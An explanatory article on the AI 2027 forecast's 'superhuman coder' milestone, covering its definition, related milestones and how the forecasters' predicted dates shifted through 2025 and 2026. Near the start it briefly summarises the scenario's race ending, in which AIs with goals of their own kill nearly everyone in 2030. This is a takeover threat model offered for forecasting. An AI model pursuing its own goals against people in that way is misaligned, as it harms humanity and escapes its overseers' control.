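# The superhuman coder milestone in AI forecasts and how its predicted date has moved

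## What is AI 2027, and why does its story turn on a coding milestone?

AI 2027 is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the forecaster Eli Lifland, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in livelier prose. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, when its AI surpasses people at every cognitive task. The turning point comes in March 2027, when OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does all the programming in AI research better than the company's best engineer, much faster and in many copies.

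The story has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and AIs with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control of the technology. The authors aimed for accuracy and don't recommend either ending. The AI Futures Project also runs the story as a tabletop exercise, in which participants play out the arrival of advanced AI. The exercise starts in April 2027, just after an American company has built the superhuman coder.

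### The storyline

The first coding agents, programs that take an instruction and work through many steps on their own, appear in 2025. They are expensive and unreliable, but they sometimes save a programmer days. OpenBrain's managers focus on AIs that can speed up AI research itself, because faster research would keep them ahead of their American and Chinese rivals. By early 2026 a model named Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace, and Chinese spies steal the model a month later.

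Agent-3, the superhuman coder, follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress rises to only four times its normal pace. It reaches ten times the normal pace by June. In September, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, raises it to fifty times, or a year of progress every week. Superintelligence arrives in December.

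Kokotajlo and colleagues are more confident in the first half of the story than the second. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI begins to change those trends, and they thought progress from research engineer to superintelligence could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027, the year in the title, was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. The mode and median differ when a distribution is lopsided, as forecasts of new technology usually are, because the event can come only a little earlier than expected but can come decades later.

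Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 8% chance of happening in 2026, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027. The running total is 47% at the end of 2029 and 55% at the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030. This forecaster could honestly set a story in 2027 while thinking it 76% likely that the event will happen later.

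The story also kept its 2027 date for a practical reason. Lifland told Daniel Filan, in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), that 2027 had been close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By publication that median had moved later, but shifting the whole story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting.

### Why coding comes first

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide research on AI software into selecting experiments (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results) and implementing them (writing the code, running it and watching for faults). Unlike an AI that learns to draft contracts, an AI that takes over implementation speeds up the research that produces its own successor, and the successor speeds it up further.

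AI 2027 predicts that AI will master implementation first because of how developers train models. Human-written code is plentiful, and a computer can test new code within seconds. A choice between two research directions may take months to prove right or wrong, and few records of such choices exist. Skill at making these choices and learning from results is called research taste. In the story, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at engineering, but its research taste only matches the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists.

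Coding also has the advantage that forecasters can measure it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives programming tasks to people and models and reports each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

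Lifland says that before METR published its trend, Kokotajlo relied largely on intuition. Models seemed to him good at almost everything except long tasks that require them to notice and correct their own mistakes, and he thought a few more rounds of scaled-up training might fix that. Once METR published the trend, the group could extend it. If it kept accelerating, by March 2027 models would be able to do tasks that take humans years, with 80% reliability. Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed this would be enough for a superhuman coder, but said they were very unsure of the threshold.

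Coding is central to the story for two reasons, one about AI and the other about how the forecast was made. Lifland described the method to Filan as extrapolating to the automation of coding and then reasoning about what comes afterwards. Far more data supports the first step than the second.

### Why much faster coding gives only modestly faster research

The authors measure the benefit as an AI research speedup, which the 2025 papers call the AI R&D progress multiplier. A speedup of 5 means a company makes as much progress on its software in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. The measure accounts for everything that takes time, including waiting for experiments to finish.

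Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times faster than a company's engineers but speed up research only fivefold (fourfold in the scenario itself). Experiments would still have to run, and people would still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding took up half of a project's time and then became instantaneous, the project would go only twice as fast.

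They get from there to 5 by asking what a company could do with nearly free code:

- It could give all its chips to the most important project for a while, since that project would no longer leave them idle while someone programs (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times).
- It could redesign experiments to be smaller (1.2 to 2).
- It could catch bugs before a run and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2).
- It could test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5).

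But they also allow for a possible loss, a factor of 0.8 to 1, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Multiplying the ranges gives a central estimate of 5.8, which they lower to 5.

These ranges are all guesses, as the two authors say. Their method is also questionable because it gave a speedup of 417 when they extended it to an AI that does all of the research. They found that too high and settled on 25, relying mostly on surveys of researchers.

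Most of the gains on the list come from using chips better, because the company is short of them. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers at leading companies depend more heavily on computing, so they lowered the figure to 40% and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. A research staff that thought and worked 30 times faster with the same chips would have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of its own working time, so it would progress at 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times the normal rate.

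Better research taste eases this shortage in a way that more code cannot, because well-chosen experiments yield more from the same chips. Lifland now expects that a very fast takeoff, if one happens, would come mostly from research taste. He recalled that in the group's newer model, even unlimited coding labour speeds up research by a factor of only around 15 if taste is held fixed.

The speedup also applies to only part of AI progress. Forecasters often track capability by effective compute, which is the amount of computing used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms and data. A company that doubles its training compute and makes its algorithms twice as efficient raises its effective compute fourfold. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past progress to algorithms and half to more computing. A superhuman coder speeds up work on algorithms but can't quickly increase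 computing power, which depends on chip factories and power stations. OpenBrain's tenfold speedup in June 2027 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

Even the algorithmic half of progress has a limit. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving every year, and research then becomes 100 times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the easy improvements ran out.

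### From the coder to superintelligence

Three more milestones follow the coder in the story. The superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, including the parts that need research taste. The superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at that job than any person, and artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task. The table lists the story's dates beside the medians Kokotajlo and Lifland computed by assuming that the coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing.

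| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast (80% interval) | AI research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | assumed | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

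AI 2027 estimates how long each step would take human researchers without AI, then divides by the speedup from AI. The median estimate for humans alone to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher is four years. At a constant speedup of 5, that would shrink to about ten months. The simulated median is only about four months because the speedup climbs towards 25 along the way, and because the forecast includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

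The four-year figure depends on what the coder lacks. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 55% chance that it lacks suitable practice. In that case, OpenBrain's engineers could build training exercises in which teams of AIs carry out research projects, and the coder would write most of the software. They give the remaining 30% to a deeper obstacle that people would need years to overcome, such as an AI that needs far more examples than a human scientist does, or that cannot learn without a clear right answer. Readers who think this last case is the most likely should expect a much longer pause after the coder than the one in the story.

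The later steps have less evidence behind them. For the last one, the authors' median estimate is 95 years of unaided human work, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million. Such estimates shrink to months only because of the enormous speedups in the right-hand column. The pace of these steps also depends on when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland argues that if it arrives early, reaching that capability must have taken little computing power and few new ideas, and the next steps probably will too. A later arrival would suggest slower progress afterwards.

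### Earlier and later scenarios

Kokotajlo had written an earlier forecast, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which goes year by year from 2022 to 2026. Its decisive advance is the "bureaucracy", an arrangement of several language models that pass work to one another, rather than a coding milestone. Developers train these arrangements on games, first the negotiation game Diplomacy and then many others, and useful AI assistants emerge in 2026. Kokotajlo looked back on the essay with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had been right about the agents but wrong about the games, because companies had trained the agents on mathematics, coding and web research. He also pointed out that AI 2027 is the harder forecast because it covers more technological transitions in fewer years.

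Two works by other people came in between. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model measures takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, and it doesn't treat any single job as pivotal. Lifland says his group's later model borrows Davidson's treatment of diminishing returns, in which each extra unit of research effort improves the software by less. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) puts the turning point at the automated AI researcher, an AI that does the entire job, after which a decade of algorithmic progress might fit into a year. AI 2027 splits that job in two and has AI automate the coding half first.

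The group's next scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, came out in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as "a wish list" rather than a prediction. The announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* dates only one milestone, superintelligence, which would have come in 2030 but is held back until 2040 by the American and Chinese governments. The announcement has no coding milestone, and the decisive event is a political choice. The group's forecasting work still has a coding milestone, but a less demanding one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the superhuman coder with an "automated coder" as a key milestone on the way to superintelligence. Lifland told Filan that the automated coder is the weaker of the two, since it must be able to replace a company's human coders but need not match a workforce 30 times faster and 30 times larger.

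## What must an AI do to count as a superhuman coder?

The superhuman coder milestone in AI 2027 depends on how skilled AI agents are compared with a company's best engineer, how fast they work, how many the company can run and how much computing power they need. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement that estimates when the milestone will arrive, gives the full definition. A company has a superhuman coder once it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. On average, each agent must complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The agents must also be able to handle coding tasks from every researcher's specialty.

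### What each clause requires

A company with 1,000 research engineers would have to be able to run 30,000 agents, each doing the work of 30 copies of its best engineer. Together, the agents would do the work of 900,000 copies. If the company owned a million AI chips, all the agents would have to run on 50,000 of them.

Faster agents can speed up some work that extra copies can't. One agent would take 80 minutes to do a job that takes the best engineer a 40-hour week. Thirty equally good engineers couldn't do it that quickly if each step depends on the one before, as often happens when tracking down a bug. Extra copies help with work that can be done in parallel, such as preparing many experiments at once.

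Speed here means how quickly an agent finishes a task. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that the agents need not write or think 30 times faster than people. An agent that wrote code at a hundred times human speed could fall short if it then spent days fixing that code. A slower agent could qualify if it rarely wasted time on approaches that failed.

The 5% limit leaves most of the company's chips free for training and experiments. It also means that an AI with all the necessary skills would not count as a superhuman coder if it cost too much to run. Lifland estimated that getting from human cost and speed to the required level would take a median of 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months.

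A superhuman coder must cover every specialty, so an AI that beats one star engineer at their specialty but is mediocre elsewhere doesn't count. Lifland and Jurkovic require the AI to do as good a job as all the company's programmers combined. If one top engineer excels at making code run faster on chips and another at building data pipelines, the AI has to match both.

In the companion forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland set the number of agents at 30 times the company's "human researchers" rather than its research engineers. If the example company had 2,000 researchers, including its 1,000 research engineers, it would need 60,000 agents instead of 30,000. This factor of two is small compared with the forecast's other uncertainties, but it shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland meant these numbers as a rough standard.

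The definition requires an AI to carry out experiments, but not to choose them. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture elite human scientists directing large teams of agents, which quickly build and run whatever the scientists ask for. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, but they don't require it.

### The automated coder, and what it means to replace a staff

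AI Futures Project described the automated coder, its less demanding milestone from December 2025, as an AI that fully automates a company's coding, "replacing the project's entire coding staff". In the test used in the group's model, the AI replaces all the human coders at a present-day company and can use 5% of the company's computing power. It qualifies if work goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI.

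Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This layoff test is close to the footnote, but it is much weaker than "replacing the entire coding staff" sounds, because a company can pass it and still badly need its engineers.

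Suppose a project would take a company's engineers 100 days without AI. An AI can do 95 days' worth of the work almost instantly, but it is 20 times slower than the engineers on the other five days' worth, so it would also need about 100 days alone. Together they finish in five days, because the engineers do the part that the AI is bad at. If the AI improves slightly, the company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but losing the engineers would still lengthen the project from five days to almost 100.

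Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give Kokotajlo's median estimate that the automated coder corresponds to a coding uplift of 20, meaning that engineers work 20 times faster with AI than without it. The median in their full model is 32. If the AI alone only just matches the engineers alone, and the computing power is the same in both comparisons, then nearly all of the 20-fold gain comes from engineers and AI working together.

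The AI in the example would not be a superhuman coder. Even if the programmers it is compared with were all as good as the company's best engineer, it would have to finish the 100-day project by itself in a little over three days, and the hard part alone takes it 100 days. However, "on average" could mean the average of the AI's speed advantages on separate tasks, in which case huge advantages on the easy tasks would outweigh its slowness on the hard part. The requirement that the AI match all the programmers combined suggests that Lifland and Jurkovic meant total time.

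Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, draws the same distinction for whole sectors of the economy in an essay for Planned Obsolescence. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can make any progress at all without people, "parity" when losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output, as it would in chess. The layoff test corresponds to parity in coding. Cotra expects people to be better than AI at many important subtasks when parity first arrives.

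People can depend heavily on machines that can't replace them, as farmers do. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% without farm machines, but they would fall by 100% without farmers, because tractors don't run farms on their own. Cotra had earlier defined AI research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. Firing the engineers in the 100-day example would slow the work by about 95%, so it would not meet that definition. Cotra warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple" the median forecast.

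AI Futures Project briefly explained that it switched milestones because the automated coder seemed more appropriate, and noted that it has "a weaker efficiency requirement". In the company with 1,000 engineers, an automated coder has to match those 1,000 people rather than 900,000 copies of the best one. Both milestones allow the AI to use 5% of the company's computing power. An automated coder must still do all the coding without help, but it may do parts of it slowly. Its predicted date therefore depends less on guessing how quickly a capable AI will become 30 times faster and efficient enough to run in huge numbers.

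### The superhuman AI researcher

In November 2026, the group made the superhuman AI researcher, which must also decide what to work on, its main forecasting target. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI.

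Kokotajlo and Lifland first defined a superhuman coder in April 2025 as an AI that could do the best researcher's whole job at 30 times the speed, with 30 times as many agents. In December 2025, AI Futures Project dropped both multipliers from the definition and separated research taste from coding.

| Milestone | What the AI must match | Extra speed and copies | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
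| Superhuman coder (April 2025) | The company's best engineer, on coding | 30 times each | 5% |
| Automated coder (December 2025) | All the company's human coders, working without AI | None | 5% |
| Superhuman AI researcher (April 2025) | The company's best researcher, on the whole job | 30 times each | 5% |
| Superhuman AI researcher (December 2025) | The company's researchers, if all had the research taste of the best one; must also be an automated coder | None | 1% for research taste, 5% for coding |

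Research taste gets the smaller share of computing power because companies now spend more human labour on coding than on thinking up and choosing experiments.

The December 2025 version requires a superhuman AI researcher to be an automated coder too, so it cannot arrive before the automated coder, though the two could arrive together.

The November 2026 wording again compares AI alone with people alone. This test is harder than the one for the automated coder, because the AI has to beat the best researchers in the world, not just the company's present staff. Still, passing it doesn't strictly imply that people have nothing left to add, although AI Futures Project had described the milestone in December as making all human researchers obsolete.

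### Is the milestone well defined?

A superhuman coder has to do all the coding in AI research, so the definition depends on what counts as coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that their split between selecting experiments and implementing them is a simplification. They call the real process "fractal", because a big loop of ideas and tests contains many smaller ones. An engineer thinks of a feature, drafts it, runs the code, looks at the result and tries something else. A team may do several tiny trial runs before its one small experiment of the week. Each time, someone judges whether an odd result is a bug or a finding, and whether it is worth another day. These judgments take research taste on a small scale, so an AI without it would be a poor engineer.

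This is a problem for the definition. The authors expect the first superhuman coder to have at least median research taste, but that only partly answers it. They accept that coding skill and research taste come together, but they don't settle how much research taste the job needs. The layoff test doesn't need a list of tasks because it compares the AI with people who hold a certain job. But if those people make research decisions as part of that job, the AI has to make them too. The superhuman AI researcher is the clearest of the three milestones in this respect because it covers both coding and research.

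Much of engineering also involves finding out what other people want. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who contributed to the forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic, pointed out that an AI would have to weigh the unclear and changing preferences of dozens of colleagues. Lifland worried about underestimating "work that is hard to even describe as 'tasks'". Lifland and Jurkovic count such work as part of the milestone. They say that on the way to it, an AI must become able to build software from only a vague description and handle several projects that depend on one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of writing secure, clean code that faithfully captures what the scientist in charge intended. An AI that needs a perfect specification therefore isn't a superhuman coder, even if it does well on tests that supply one. This makes the objection a better argument against the predicted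 date than against the definition.

Uneven skills are a bigger problem because they make it hard to tell how close an AI is to the milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic had to choose the success rate that a superhuman coder would need on long tasks. They thought somewhat less than 50% would be enough if its skills were as even as those of the human staff. But an early 2025 AI that completed 40% of tasks at human cost and speed would probably complete only 45 to 50% if given ten times as long, because it couldn't do many of the others at all. They thought an AI like that might need a success rate above 90%. They expected a superhuman coder to have more even skills and settled on 80%, which they called highly uncertain.

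AI's abilities have since proved more uneven than some experts expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on a class of easily checked software engineering tasks than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times longer. A commenter on the post suggested that the very long tasks are also easy to divide among many agents that each have little information about the whole. If so, AI would look less impressive on work that is harder to divide.

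Lifland told Filan that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI must be to reach either coding milestone. He and Jurkovic wrote the definition of a superhuman coder together, but in April 2025 Lifland's median for the time horizon such an AI would need was ten years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to the automated coder. These disagreements are mostly about how to translate a definition into a test score, so they cast more doubt on time horizons as a measure than on the idea of the milestone.

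Steve Newman, a software engineer, challenged the milestones in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Amdahl's law says that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much the whole can speed up. In the discussion under the post, Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, which together make up at least 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster. Newman also asked which activities the milestones include. To him, "superhuman AI researcher" sounded like someone who designs algorithms, but making better models also takes people who gather data, keep the training systems running and check for safety problems.

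The reply was that the milestones already rule out such bottlenecks. If an AI was so bad at some activity that it held everything up, it would not be a superhuman researcher. One of the scenario's authors softened this a little, saying the AI could be worse than people at a few activities, but only slightly, since it had to do the whole job 30 times faster. Newman accepted the point in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and admitted misunderstanding the superhuman AI researcher milestone in particular, but still found the very high speedups hard to believe.

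Newman's concession settles what the term means, but much of the original worry remains. If an AI must have almost no weak spots to count as a superhuman coder, removing them may take a long time. Newman's request for a list of activities AI is still bad at was a good one, because the people who can identify those activities are best placed to remove the weak spots.

Another problem is that the job keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* notes that technology has dramatically changed what software engineers do without automating the occupation. In the Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over*, the economist Lukas Freund says that when machines take over information processing, workers in many occupations spend more of their time on coordination, communication and negotiation. An engineer who used to write code may now spend the day directing agents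 and reading the code they write.

Both definitions use a fixed version of the job. Lifland and Jurkovic ask whether the AI could do the programmers' "current work", and AI Futures Project imagines placing it in a present-day company. The question can then be answered in principle, although an outsider would find the answer hard to check. A company could also have an AI able to replace its whole coding staff of 2025 and still employ plenty of engineers, most of them doing work that hardly existed in 2025.

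## What dates were predicted, and how have they moved?

The AI 2027 team moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In November 2026, Lifland and his co-authors expected AI to take over all of AI research, including coding, in 2027.

The table lists two kinds of median. An overall median is a forecaster's final judgment. A model median is the middle result of many simulation runs, in which the forecaster's estimates vary at random within their stated ranges. Two models produced the 2025 figures for the superhuman coder. One extends METR's trend in time horizons, and the other starts from a test of research engineering and adds time for the skills the test leaves out. The date ranges are 80% intervals, so the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before the first date and a 10% chance that it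 arrives after the second.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Kind of figure | Date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Overall median | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | Overall median | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch (three forecasters) | Superhuman coder | Overall median | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |
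| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Model median, time horizons | 2027 | 2025 to 2039 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Model median, benchmark | December 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | Model median, time horizons | 2027 | 2025 to 2033 |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | Model median, benchmark | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | Model median, benchmark | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 |
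| May 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Model median, time horizons | February 2029 | 2026 to 2052 |
| May 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Model median, benchmark | March 2030 | 2026 to 2095 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Overall median | Late 2029 | – |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Overall median | Early or mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Overall median | Mid-2028 | – |
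| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Overall median | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Overall median | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | Overall median | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Overall median | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| November 2026 | Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and co-authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Overall judgment | Probably in 2027 | – |

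### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

None of the overall medians that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 fell in 2027, although both had at least one model that gave that year. Kokotajlo's median was close to Jurkovic's. Scott Alexander reported in *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Alexander and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning perhaps a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

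In May 2025, Lifland revised both models in response to feedback, and their medians moved to 2029 and 2030. His overall forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) also moved later. The group uses AGI to mean a "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's AGI median went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, because of the corrections and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. It reached 2035 in November, as early results came in from the group's next model.

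That model appeared in December 2025 and used the automated coder as its milestone. Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone was late 2029. Sources differ on whether Lifland's was early or mid-2032, but the difference is small compared with the forecast's uncertainty.

Three months later, AI Futures Project moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. Their TED-AI medians moved by a similar amount. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again, by a smaller amount. Halstead, who published a forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident and gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, compared with the model's 70%.

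The three August forecasters nearly agree on how soon the automated coder could arrive, but disagree much more about how long it could take. Each gave it a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027. Kokotajlo was 90% sure that it would arrive within four years, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 44 years. Their medians are only about two years apart, so comparing medians misses most of this disagreement. The April 2025 ranges also start close together, within a year of one another, and end more than a decade apart.

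Some of the movement may come from a change in the question. The 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder assumed no catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. The notes to the December model implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but Lifland and colleagues later admitted that they had not thought much about this and that some of them had been assuming no slowdowns. Since August 2026, all their forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who had been allowing for new regulation could therefore have moved to an earlier date without learning anything new about AI.

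The November 2026 revision was much bigger. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one was likely in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

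They tried several methods, and most of them pointed to 2027:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty about the inputs.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.
- Rerunning the AI Futures Model, and keeping only the simulated histories that matched the present speedup they inferred from METR's report, gave a median of February 2027.

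The last of these dates was three months away. The date moved later when they also required the simulated histories to match their estimate of the smaller speedup in May 2026, because progress then accelerates less steeply. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

The November forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive by the end of 2027 implies the same for the automated coder, since such a researcher must also be an automated coder. This hardly changes Kokotajlo's August median, but it brings Lifland's forward by at least two years in less than three months, faster than any of his previous revisions.

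The forecasts assumed no slowdown, but at the end of November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next big training run by six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland also estimated that keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expected this to delay the researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027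 and covered every small improvement to a model. All of these delays are much smaller than the group's own revisions during the year.

### Why the models moved further than the forecasters

AI Futures Project announced that its improved December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the models published with AI 2027. People often say that the team pushed its forecast back by that much, but the figure compares only the models. AI Futures Project explained in the announcement that its overall views rest only partly on its models and also draw on intuition, which it defended as a necessary part of forecasting.

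The forecasters' own medians moved less. Lifland's went from 2030 for a superhuman coder to 2032 for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone. His date for either milestone alone must therefore have moved by somewhat more than two years. Kokotajlo's AGI median went from 2028 to December 2030.

Lifland's median moved less than his models' forecasts because he had never fully trusted the April 2025 versions. Those versions predicted 2027 and December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for mistakes, missing factors and other methods that gave later dates. His estimate therefore already included part of the correction the team later made to the models.

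His forecasts also differ from the newer model's output. In January 2026 his median for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. Treating the model's output as his forecast would therefore put the automated coder too early and overstate the wait between the two milestones by about three years.

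In August 2026, Lifland reviewed his first overall forecast and thought 2030 seemed more accurate for the superhuman coder than the model's December 2028. By November, that judgment looked much weaker. If a company has an AI in 2027 that can outdo the world's best researchers, it will probably have something close to a superhuman coder well before 2030.

### How newspapers confused the mode with the median

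In January 2026, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror published similar stories about Kokotajlo. AI Futures Project replied that the reports contained substantial errors and that three of the four wrongly implied the team had been confident about 2027.

The main error was comparing 2027, the team's old most likely year, with a different kind of number, the date shown on the group's website. The December model gave that date when every input was set to Lifland's median. The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post all mistook it for Kokotajlo's view. The Washington Post also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median.

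This kind of comparison can produce an apparent delay when nobody has changed their mind. In the lopsided forecast described earlier, the most likely year was 2027 and the median was 2030. A reporter who cited the first number in April and the second in January would report a three-year delay, even if the forecast had not changed.

The date on the website was not strictly a median either, because it came from running the model with its inputs set to their medians. Suppose a project has two steps, each equally likely to take half a year, one year or five years. The median for each step is one year, so a model run this way predicts two years for the project. But in five of the nine equally likely combinations, the project takes at least five and a half years, which is the true median. The gap in the group's model may be smaller or go in the opposite direction, but AI Futures Project says the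 two figures can differ significantly.

One of the scenario's authors wrote that the story was close to most of the team's modes, which were mostly around 2027 or 2028. But Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, working out what would happen next, and one reader objected that this method gives dates that are too early. If each of ten steps will most likely take three months but could easily take a year, a story in which every step takes three months will last two and a half years, but it is very likely that at least one step would run late.

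The newspapers got the direction right, since Kokotajlo's median had moved later by more than two years. AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, conceding that a correct comparison was "tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It acknowledged that people other than journalists had also had trouble following the changes. It had already added a note about the mode to AI 2027 the previous November, and it now changed the website to display Kokotajlo's settings by default.

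The title AI 2027 didn't help, because it makes the scenario look like a prediction for 2027 regardless of its caveats. One author later wrote that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title. In the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team said it had written to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article.

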